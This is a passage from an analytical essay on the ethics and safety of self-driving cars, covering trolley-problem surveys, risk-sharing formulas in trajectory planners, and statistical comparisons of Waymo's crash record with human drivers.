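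The best data on ordinary people's judgements come from the Moral Machine website, which also presented visitors with the classic trolley cases, which involve no cars. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed 70,000 people's answers to these cases.

| Share who would sacrifice one to save five | All philosophers who answered | Philosophers who chose a side | Visitors, average of 42 countries |
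|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the switch | 63% | 83% | 81% |
| Push the man | 22% | 28% | 51% |

Philosophers who took a side were no less willing to flip the switch than the website's visitors. Philosophers as a whole appear much less willing because 23% of them gave some other answer, which could mean that they were undecided, while the visitors had to pick one of two pictures. Bigman and Gray's experiment on equal treatment showed how much the option of declining to choose can change a result.

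Philosophers and visitors still differ on the footbridge case, but the two surveys are not strictly comparable. The philosophers answered a one-line question about what one ought to do, while the visitors saw drawings and a full description of what "the man in blue" could do. The lay figure also gives every country equal weight, whatever its size. The visitors were disproportionately young, male and college-educated, as in the main Moral Machine experiment. Age may matter a good deal, because Awad and colleagues cite evidence that people born after 1990 accept footbridge-style sacrifices more readily than earlier generations.

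Ordinary people also disagree among themselves. In all 42 countries, visitors were most willing to flip the switch and least willing to push. Support for a third case, in which the switch sends the trolley round a loop where one person's body stops it, fell in between (72%). But the level of support varied widely between countries, and Americans were much more willing to sacrifice someone than Chinese or Japanese visitors were. Support tended to be higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships. Awad and colleagues suspect that where this is harder, it is riskier to hold a view that makes friends distrust you.

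Philosophical training does not appear to explain the footbridge gap. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 academics from other fields. Both groups rated the same trolley cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In provisional figures from the draft, *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, the philosophers judged pushing slightly less harshly than the other academics did. This is the opposite of what the two big surveys imply, although the comparison group was highly educated and does not represent the general public.

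Schwitzgebel and Cushman mainly studied how stable the judgments were. Participants rated the switch case 3.2 on average if they saw it first, but 4.2 if they had just considered pushing or dropping someone to his death. The philosophers' judgments were no more stable than the others'. Of the professors who specialise in ethics, 26% rated the two cases as morally equal when the switch came first, and 56% did so when it came second. Asking people to reflect and making them wait before they answered did not make their judgments more stable.

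Wording also affected the philosophers' choices. In one scenario, participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. The first would certainly save 200, and the second had a one in four chance of saving everyone. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the riskier option when the options were worded in terms of how many people "will be saved", and 79% chose it when the same options were worded in terms of how many "will die". Among the other academics, the share rose from 43% to 83%.

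The AV experts in Basel also changed their minds, but they did so when an interviewer changed the facts of the crash, whereas the philosophers shifted when only the order or wording changed, which no one would give as a reason. A company that asks ethicists to rate its cars' manoeuvres should therefore vary the order and wording of the cases, as it would for any other panel. It should also ask for the reasons behind each rating, because other people can examine them and ethicists have more practice than most at giving them.

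## How should a car share out risk in ordinary driving?

A car should probably keep each person's risk below a set limit and, within that limit, keep total risk low without putting most of it on one road user. The Munich planner works roughly this way, and surveys suggest the public could accept it. Nobody has settled what the limit should be, or how much extra total risk is worth accepting to spread it more evenly.

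These questions come up on every trip. A car driving between a truck and a cyclist has to choose a position in its lane, and moving away from one brings it closer to the other. If it drives faster past parked cars, its passenger arrives sooner, but the car has less time to stop for a child who steps out.

Someone at Google had noticed such choices years before the company ran any taxis. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes a 2014 Google patent for a car that moves away from a large vehicle on one side, even if this brings it closer to a small one on the other. The patent also mentions leaving more room for vulnerable road users. These two ideas conflict when there is a truck on the left and a cyclist on the right. The patent does not show what the cars actually do.

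Waymo has called avoiding cycle lanes "too high a bar" for its cars, according to road.cc's *New patent enables driverless taxis to brake or swerve* (2026). When a taxi pulls into a cycle lane, its passenger may gain a convenient stop, but any cyclist behind has to brake or move out into traffic.

Krügel (2024), in a doctoral thesis also called *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argues that ethicists and engineers have each studied half of the problem, because risk depends on both the probability of a crash and its severity. Ethicists have mostly asked who should be hurt once a crash is certain, and engineers have asked how to make crashes less likely.

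### Estimating one person's risk

The Munich planner estimates the risk to each road user by combining the probability of a collision with an estimate of the harm. Geisslinger and colleagues get the probability from a neural network that predicts where everyone is going and how uncertain those predictions are. They base the harm estimate, which runs from 0 to 1, on how often similar collisions in US crash records caused serious injury.

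The main input to the harm estimate is how abruptly the collision would change the person's speed. For road user A hit by road user B, the formula is:

Δv(A) = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) × √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2·v(A)·v(B)·cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. Suppose a car weighing 1,500 kg and travelling at 40 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist travelling at 20 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. The square root gives their difference in speed, 20 km/h. The cyclist's speed then changes by about 19 km/h and the car's by about 1 km/h. The collision therefore poses very different risks to the two parties, which a single figure for "the risk of a crash" would not show.

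The planner takes the highest risk at any moment as the risk of the whole path, because the chances of hitting someone at successive moments are not independent. This simplification matters morally because driving close beside a cyclist for several seconds scores no worse than passing quickly at the same distance, although most cyclists would find the longer encounter far more unpleasant.

The estimate also depends on what the car detects about people. In November 2026, road.cc reported that Waymo had filed a patent on reading body posture so that a car can recognise and respond to a falling cyclist or pedestrian. A planner that receives only a box labelled "cyclist" would underestimate the probability of a collision with a falling cyclist, even if its weights were fair.

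### Five principles in one planner

One of the planner's principles is a ceiling on risk. Geisslinger and colleagues suggest the safety of today's human drivers as a first guide for setting it, but expect the public to demand considerably more safety.

The other four principles make up the risk part of the cost function:

risk cost = w(B)·J(B) + w(E)·J(E) + w(M)·J(M) − w(B)·J(R)

| Term | What it measures on a given path | Principle |
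|---|---|---|
| J(B) | The average risk to all road users | Keep the total low |
| J(E) | The average difference in risk between two road users | Treat people equally |
| J(M) | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely | Protect the worst-off |
| J(R) | The risk to people who are responsible for the danger, in proportion to their responsibility | Take responsibility into account |

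The weights, written w, determine how much each principle counts. Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights but did not recommend any particular values. They think society should agree on the values.

The third term is a strange version of maximin, because it ignores probability. Suppose one path carries a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 0.9, and another a one-in-ten chance of a harm of 0.5. This term ranks the second path as better, though almost anyone would choose the first. To limit the problem, the planner raises the harm to a power of 1 or more, which shrinks the term's influence on the total but never changes which path it ranks as better.

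Responsibility is even harder to account for. The planner works out the area a road user could physically and legally reach. If a collision would happen outside this area because the person broke a traffic rule, the planner gives their risk less weight. It also assigns a little responsibility to every motor vehicle because of its mass, and some to a driver who could hit the vehicle in front. Accounting for responsibility is partly meant to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars they know will stop.

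Geisslinger and colleagues concede that the planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for his life. They also say that the formula never makes the car increase a responsible person's risk for no benefit, but the version in their preprint does not guarantee this. It divides the total risk, but not the deduction for responsibility, by the number of road users. If the formula is read literally, these two terms together would reward the car, in a case with four road users, for endangering anybody who was more than a quarter responsible. Dividing both terms by the same number would fix this.

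### Three paths

A simpler example shows how the principles can conflict. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on the left, in the middle or on the right. The invented figures below give the expected harm to each person. Expected harm includes probability, so the "worst-off" person here is the one at highest risk.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Oncoming driver | 6 | 3 | 1 |
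| Passenger | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 10 | 9 |
| Highest individual risk | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Sum of differences between pairs | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Total plus differences | 18 | 16 | 21 |

A car that minimises total risk goes right, which puts more of the risk on the cyclist. A car that follows maximin takes the middle path, where the worst-off person's risk is lowest, at 5. A car designed only to equalise risk goes left, where everyone is equally badly off. That is absurd, because all three people would be safer in the middle. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, and it is a good reason never to use equality as the only principle.

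If the car adds the total risk to the differences in risk, it takes the middle path, which is a sensible compromise. The two don't need equal weight, because the car takes this path whenever the weight on the differences is between one sixth and four thirds of the weight on the total. Below that range the car goes right, and above it the car goes left.

A ceiling on each person's risk can produce the same result without any term for equality. A ceiling of 6 rules out the right-hand path, and the car then takes the middle path because its total risk is lower than that of the left. A ceiling is also easier to explain to the cyclist than a weighted sum. But if the ceiling were 4, every path would exceed it and the planner would have to fall back on its risk formula, so a ceiling cannot fully replace the other principles.

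In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) suggests another approach, which gives a life more weight as its loss becomes more likely. A simple way to do something similar is to square each person's figure before adding. The totals are then 108 for the left path, 38 for the middle and 51 for the right, so the car again takes the middle.

The middle path comes out best under three quite different formulas, which is some reason to trust it. But this is an easy case, because the middle path adds only one unit of total risk and lowers the cyclist's risk by two. If its total were 17, the case for choosing the lowest total would be much stronger. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the Munich planner on related grounds in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they object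 that the planner takes some principles out of context, and that these principles can directly oppose one another in certain scenarios.

None of these formulas accounts for who benefits from the risk. Goodall objects that managing risk this way transfers it from one person to another without anyone's consent, which may be legal but seems unfair. He borrows questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who distinguishes the people exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. When a robotaxi overtakes a cyclist, the cyclist bears most of the risk, the passenger saves time, and the company chooses the weights and earns the fare. Even a small risk needs more justification in that case than when someone takes it for their own benefit.

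### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that considered only the car's own risk, and with a standard one that ignored risk. They examined the 100 highest risks for each group of road users and found that the ethical planner exposed cyclists, pedestrians and others outside the car to much less risk than the selfish one did. The car's own risk was similar under both.

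IEAI, the university institute that funded the work, reported that cyclists face higher risks under a selfish planner. This is close to true by design, since the ethical planner was designed to lower the estimated risks that the researchers then compared. The crashes in the simulation are a more independent test, and in them the two planners did similar amounts of harm to vulnerable road users. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this similarity to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of crashes. They also left the responsibility principle out of the tests because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

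*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, published in February 2026, adds that people on the same road can face different risks because they know different things. A self-driving car overtaking in another driver's blind spot may have precise information about where both vehicles are going, while the other driver doesn't know it is there. The planner in this study therefore estimates how predictable the car is to everyone else. The paper's criticism that the Munich planner ignores all such differences between road users is only partly correct. The Munich planner accounts for the fact that a collision harms a cyclist more than a car's occupants, but not for what the cyclist can see.

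The researchers simulated 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge and 65 from recordings of a US highway. They ran each scenario with the egoistic, altruistic and collective settings, which count the risk to the car, to others, or to both equally. For the altruistic and collective settings, they also varied how uncertain other road users were about the car's movements.

| Collective planner compared with egoistic planner | Change in risk |
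|---|---|
| Each other road user | 8.4% to 22.3% lower |
| The car itself | 7.5% to 8.7% higher |

The collective car hardly lost any time. At the T-junctions, it travelled about 52 metres on average in each scenario, within 1.2% of the egoistic car's distance. It merged more boldly when others could easily predict its movements, and waited for a larger gap when they could not.

The altruistic planner had the worst overall result. Compared with the collective planner, it put the car at much greater risk without making others consistently much safer. At the T-junctions, the car also came slightly closer to other vehicles, on average, than it did under the egoistic planner. So a car that ignores the risk to its own passengers is not necessarily safer for anyone else.

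These results support counting everyone's risk, but they come from simulations in which other vehicles never reacted to the car. The researchers also set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, because models that could estimate it are still at an early stage. None of the three settings focuses on cyclists or pedestrians, whose risk differs most from the car's.

### Safe distances and blame

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the model from Mobileye, avoids the problem of weighing one person's risk against another's. It defines the minimum that a car owes to everyone around it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). When one car follows another, the minimum safe distance is:

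d = v(r)·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v(r) + a·ρ)² / (2·b) − v(f)² / (2·B)

The rear car's speed is v(r) and the front car's is v(f). The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it might accelerate at a rate of up to a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car might brake at a rate of up to B. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

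Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The rear car needs about 65 metres to stop and the front car 25, so the minimum distance is about 40 metres. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 instead of 4, the distance falls to 22 metres. Whoever chooses these values is therefore setting an acceptable level of risk. Cautious values protect people better but slow the traffic, and in a busy city other drivers will move into a 40-metre gap.

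Critics often complain that the model does more to settle who is to blame for a crash than to limit the harm. Geisslinger and colleagues describe it as guaranteeing safety in the sense of "not being responsible for any accident". The formula has no term for who would be hurt, so at the same speeds and with the same brakes, it gives a motorcyclist as much room as a truck. It also treats every distance above the minimum as good enough, so a car could obey it and still take the path that is worse for a cyclist every time.

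The complaint goes a little too far, because the model also requires a car to avoid a crash that someone else has caused, if it can do so without causing another. A clear minimum is also useful because engineers can check it mathematically, without guessing how badly someone would be injured. It would work best as a first filter that rejects unsafe paths before a planner compares the risks of the others.

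### What people choose when nothing is certain

In December 2021, Krügel and Uhl asked 1,807 people where a self-driving car should drive in its lane, a question that surveys about fatal dilemmas don't answer. The sample was representative of Germany by age, gender and region. Each participant saw a self-driving car between two other road users and moved it left or right with a 99-position slider. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. Its probability was lowest in the middle and rose more and more steeply as the car approached either side.

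When each of the other cars had one occupant, people on average left the self-driving car in the middle, where a collision was least likely. When one of those cars had more occupants, they moved the self-driving car away from it, towards the car with fewer people. They accepted a higher chance of a crash to make the worst crash less likely.

In the researchers' statistical model, increasing the occupants of one car from one to five moved the self-driving car only modestly, by about nine of the 99 positions. People evidently did not think a car carrying five people should get all the available room. A real car could not follow this preference today unless vehicles transmitted their occupant numbers to each other.

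Participants who imagined themselves inside the self-driving car positioned it in much the same way. They were willing to take on a little extra risk for the sake of others. A follow-up survey confirmed that most people understood the extra risk, as 99 of 108 participants correctly answered that the middle was safest for the passenger.

Krügel and Uhl conclude that the social dilemma found by Bonnefon and colleagues may be weaker when the outcome is uncertain. This is plausible, since risking your life is easier to accept than giving it up. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, also found that the perceived risk of injury affected whether people programmed a car to save its driver or five pedestrians. But the original dilemma was a conflict between what people thought right and what they would buy, and Krügel and Uhl asked only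 where the car ought to drive. People had already approved of self-sacrifice when asked that kind of question, so a test of the dilemma would have to ask which car they would buy. Krügel and Uhl propose a version of their study in which participants lose money if their car crashes.

The German participants gave a lone cyclist slightly more room than a lone car occupant, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Every collision was fatal, so they could not have been allowing for the cyclist's greater vulnerability. Krügel and Uhl suggested that cyclists might deserve extra room because they put others in less danger.

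A larger study, Krügel and Uhl's *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (2025), did not support that idea. Among almost 11,000 participants in eight countries, it found no country where people gave cyclists an advantage beyond what their vulnerability justified. In every country, the vast majority weighed the probability of a crash against its severity, and the balance they chose hardly differed between countries. Krügel and Uhl infer that the world could agree more easily on how to share everyday risk than on whom to save in a crash. The Moral Machine found much more disagreement between countries, but part of the difference may come from the questions. The Moral Machine website asked about age, gender and status, on which cultures disagree, whereas this study mainly concerned numbers and types of vehicle.

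### Whose reasons should the car follow?

Lane position is a simple case because only safety is at stake. When a car has to cross a double yellow line to pass a cyclist, the law, the passenger's time and other people's expectations also matter. Suryana and colleagues used interviews with 18 experts to find out which considerations should count.

Their starting point is meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. Critics feared that if a weapon chose its own targets, nobody would be responsible for the deaths it caused. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued in 2018 that people can keep control of a machine without operating it, if it responds to the relevant human reasons. They call this the tracking condition. A car that overtakes because its passenger is late, and would pass just as closely whether or not the cyclist was wobbling, tracks the passenger's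 reason for hurrying but not the cyclist's reason for needing more room.

The experts mentioned 13 categories of reasons, which the researchers sorted into levels. Moral reasons include fairness and avoiding harm. Strategic reasons, such as arriving on time, concern the whole trip. Tactical reasons concern manoeuvres such as overtaking or giving way, and operational reasons concern moment-to-moment braking and steering.

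Suryana and colleagues turned the experts' preference for safety first and flexible compliance into a framework. It lets the car depart from a traffic rule if strict obedience would undermine something important, provided the departure is limited and justified. This is sensible, but "safety first", taken literally, would keep the car behind the cyclist for ever, because almost any overtaking adds some risk. Experts who would let the car pass must think that other reasons can count once the risk is low enough. The interviews do not show how high that ceiling on risk should be.

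The framework also needs limits on justified exceptions. Krügel mentions a Waymo taxi that drove on the wrong side of the road for almost half a minute to get past people on unicycles and scooters. Crossing a line briefly is reasonable when the road is clear, but after half a minute the reason for crossing is unlikely to outweigh the danger to oncoming traffic. Twelve of the 18 experts were academics, so the study is a better guide to what researchers think should matter than to how companies decide.

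### When the car learns its own weights

Nobody can look up how much weight a learned network gives to a cyclist's safety, but engineers can limit what the car does. A separate checking layer like Waymo's could enforce a minimum passing distance, such as the 1.5 metres that German law requires when a driver overtakes a cyclist in a town. This limit would not determine how the car shares out any room beyond the minimum. Two cars could both comply even if one always used the spare room to protect the cyclist and the other always used it to protect the passenger.

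An engineer could measure that difference by placing a car between two simulated vehicles, as Krügel and Uhl did with their participants, and recording where it drives. The engineer could then replace a truck with a cyclist, or raise the speed, and measure how far the car moves over in response. Waymo already simulates tens of billions of miles, so cost should not be an obstacle. Publishing the results would let outsiders judge the trade-off without seeing the code.

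Outsiders can also test cars on the road. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, reports on trials by the Belgian road-safety organisation Johanna.be of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which is a driver-assistance system despite its name. The system averaged 44 km/h in 55% of the zones with a 30 km/h limit. It also repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids cars to do this, and the supervising driver sometimes had to intervene.

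The headline is unfair, because the testers also found that the software often gave way to cyclists without being forced to. It seems to have learned to give way to cyclists in general but not the rules of a Belgian cycle street. The team tested only six such streets, and the software displayed the wrong speed limit on all of them. A company could correct that fault with a rule, but it would first have to find it, and a network trained mostly on other countries' roads doesn't show what it has failed to learn.

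## How safe must a self-driving car be before it counts as trustworthy?

A self-driving car should at least injure fewer people per mile than the human drivers around it, and Waymo's cars do so by a wide margin. Deaths are too rare for anyone to show the same for them yet. Much of the public is uneasy anyway. Some of this comes from mistakes about risk, but some concerns behaviour that crash rates don't measure, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

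### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. In its September update, Waymo compared the cars' crash rate, including crashes that weren't their fault, with that of human drivers on comparable roads.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
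| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row is based on very few crashes. Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer than human drivers would have had, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. The injury figures are more reliable. Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with the benchmark's 93, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65. The improvement was smallest in crashes where one vehicle ran into the back of another (88 instead of 169).

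A company's own figures need an outside check, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published one in July 2026. Company and police crash records are not directly comparable, because robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

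Only Waymo published the mileage needed to calculate a rate. From 2021 to 2024, its driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The results differed a good deal between cities.

| | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
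|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Two crashes are far too few to show whether Austin is really an exception. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, or from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes than expected from its benchmark.

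Rear-end crashes show a similar contrast between causing a crash and being hit. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. A car that brakes unexpectedly could be partly to blame for being hit, but these figures don't suggest that Waymo's cars are hit more often than human-driven ones.

### Which humans are the benchmark?

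The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the rate for human drivers there at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo includes an estimate of injury crashes not reported to the police, but this raises its figure only by about half. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues cover the whole urban area, including Oakland.

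Waymo's method is better suited to judging its cars, because dense streets are more dangerous for everybody. But the cars' safety advantage over human drivers does not depend on that method. Waymo's cars had 0.67 reported injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, counting all such crashes. That is about half the human rate even under the lower IIHS benchmark, which leaves out unreported crashes.

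A more basic objection is that average human driving is a poor standard. Goodall (2021) points out that the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that matches it is "somewhere between drunk and sober". Streetsblog USA (2026) also called the human standard much too low. Teoh and colleagues accept that exceeding this standard does not by itself make a car safe.

Suppose that 90 out of 100 drivers have one crash per million miles, and the other 10, who drink or speed, have 11. The average is two. A self-driving car with a rate of 1.5 is safer than the average but less safe than 90 of the 100 drivers. It is still an improvement for pedestrians, who cannot choose which drivers they encounter. But a careful driver who switches to it increases her own chance of a crash by 50%.

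Passengers therefore have reason to ask for more than average safety, and judging by Waymo's record, its cars seem safe enough to meet that standard. Even if we generously assume that impaired and reckless driving caused half the injury crashes in the benchmark, removing those crashes but none of the miles would lower the human rate only to about 1.9 per million miles, nearly three times Waymo's.

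Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for people driving the newest cars. Better brakes and airbags therefore explain little of the difference. Waymo also uses simulations to compare its software with a model of a sober driver who is looking at the danger, but it cannot calculate a crash rate from this comparison because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

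Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied the more severe crashes of driverless cars from several companies and found that 28% involved an injury, compared with 66% for human-driven vehicles. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised their share to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

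Jang studied how often a crash hurt someone, not how often cars crashed, so this finding doesn't mean that 42% of Waymo's safety advantage isn't real. Airbags are a useful check because they go off whether or not anybody is inside. Those in Waymo's own cars deployed 95% less often than expected from the benchmark. Still, a passenger deciding whether to ride would want to know the injury rate for occupied cars, and nobody can calculate it because Waymo does not publish how many miles its cars drove with a passenger.

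### Why deaths are so hard to count

Suppose that a car has r fatal crashes per mile on average. Its chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that a spotless record leaves plausible, statisticians ask which r would make such luck only 5% likely:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

After n miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on the fatal crash rate is about 3/n. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used this reasoning to ask how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles that the cars would have to drive without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed about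 12.5 years.

Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but the calculation no longer applies, because people have died in crashes involving its driverless cars. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks incidents for lawyers, dates the first to January 2025. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after another car threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. A fair count must include such cases even if the robotaxi was not at fault, because human benchmarks also count every vehicle involved.

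The formula does apply to the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, when Waymo had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles. It gives an upper bound of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. (This is higher than RAND's figure partly because a crash between two cars counts twice, once for each driver.) Waymo's record was therefore compatible with a fatal crash rate nearly three times that of human drivers. Even at the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had a one in three chance of driving those miles without a fatal crash.

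At that human rate, we would expect about six fatal crashes in Waymo's 271 million miles. The same type of calculation gives an upper bound for any actual number of fatal crashes.

| Fatal crashes in 271 million miles | 95% upper bound, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

We could be confident that Waymo's rate was below the human rate of 2.2 if it had one fatal crash, but not if it had two. At the present mileage, a single fatal crash in which a speeding driver hits a stationary robotaxi could change that conclusion. The human benchmark is also uncertain, because it comes from earlier years and a different mix of streets. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to compare deaths and does not publish a separate figure for them.

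Estimating the death rate precisely would take much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. In June 2026, Waymo reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, covering that distance would take over 40 years. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised earlier estimates of this kind for using statistics that are inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposed setting limits from the first ten fatal crashes instead.

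Serious injuries provide the best indirect evidence about deaths. The two share many causes, so a 95% fall in the two combined makes it likely that deaths have fallen too. This inference would be wrong only if the cars had a rare but unusually lethal fault, which could stay hidden for a long time. The figures also cover only surface streets, so they are weak evidence about safety on motorways, where speeds are higher.

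The miles also come from many versions of the software. A good record over six years is evidence that Waymo tests its releases well, but it doesn't rule out a serious mistake in the next one, and it isn't evidence about other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that federal data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Every operator should have to publish its mileage, as the researchers recommend, because a company that keeps it secret can't show that it is safer than anyone else.

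### Why people want more than average safety

The public has been less confident than the engineers. In YouGov's survey of eight countries in November 2026, 73% of Britons were uneasy about self-driving cars. The American Automobile Association found in early 2025 that 61% of American drivers were afraid to ride in one and only 13% would trust it. The American survey came before much of the recent expansion of robotaxis, and most of the people asked had probably never ridden in one.

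In 2021, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, who had also worked on the Moral Machine, studied how safe a self-driving car must be before people would use it. Across three studies with 4,566 participants, people wanted extremely high, perhaps unrealistically high, levels of safety. One cause is that most people think they drive more safely than others do, so a car that is merely better than average seems less safe than driving themselves. Another is that people tend to distrust an algorithm more than a human who performs equally well. Both tendencies were hard to change, and the researchers suggested that advocates of self-driving cars may be wrong to emphasize safety so much.

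The first of these tendencies is partly justified. Most drivers cannot be safer than most other drivers, but they can be safer than the average, as 90 of the 100 drivers in the example were. However, drivers are bad at telling whether they are safer than average. Their opinion of their own driving is also irrelevant to robotaxis, where the alternative is usually being driven by a stranger.

Distrust of algorithms is harder to defend when self-driving cars and human drivers are known to be equally risky, though people may also care about who is held responsible for a crash. Some caution is sensible when the risks are unknown, since a passenger can see that a taxi driver is drunk but not that a software update is faulty.

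Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argues that this reluctance costs lives. He analyzed data from nearly 100 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, according to *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (eWeek, 2025). He compares the case to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well that withholding it would be wrong.

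RAND had made a similar argument before there was much data. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, modelled how deaths would change over time depending on when the cars arrived and how quickly they improved. In *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Said (2017) reports Kalra's claim that introducing the cars when they were just better than average could save hundreds of thousands of lives. Waiting has a downside because human drivers are not getting safer. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that Americans' rate of fatal crashes has stayed at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014.

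In June, Waymo estimated that its cars were preventing one crash with a serious injury or death every eight days. At that rate, taking them off the road for a year would mean about 45 more such crashes. This assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by a person, but some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus. Even so, at Waymo's injury rate, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before they caused more injury crashes than they prevented.

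Slotkin's argument is strong for cars with a record like Waymo's. It is much weaker for a new company whose cars may or may not be 10% better than average. Doctors who stop a trial early have usually assigned patients to treatments at random and had independent experts monitor the results, and nobody has done either for robotaxis. Deploying cars too soon can also delay their wider use. Teoh and colleagues recall that two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

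### What crash rates leave out

After the IIHS study appeared, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video". This is good advice for judging how often the cars crash, but several of the incidents that worried people were not crashes.

In the United States, drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign to let children on or off. In Austin, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past buses with their stop signs out. The company issued a recall in December 2025, in the form of a software update, but the school district reported further violations after the company had tried to fix the problem. In November 2026, federal regulators sent Waymo a new query about school buses.

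The cars hit no child in Austin, so these incidents added nothing to Waymo's injury rate. But as with rare deaths, a small number of cases without harm is weak evidence of safety. If a car passes 20 stopped school buses without hitting anyone, the true chance of hitting a child could still be as high as 14% each time. The law forbids passing in order to prevent injuries, without waiting for data on how often they would occur.

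Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, by some estimates tens of millions of times a year in the United States. Waymo's cars may do it no more often per mile. But a parent can reasonably object more strongly to a fleet that keeps making the mistake after its operator knows about it, because one working update would correct every car.

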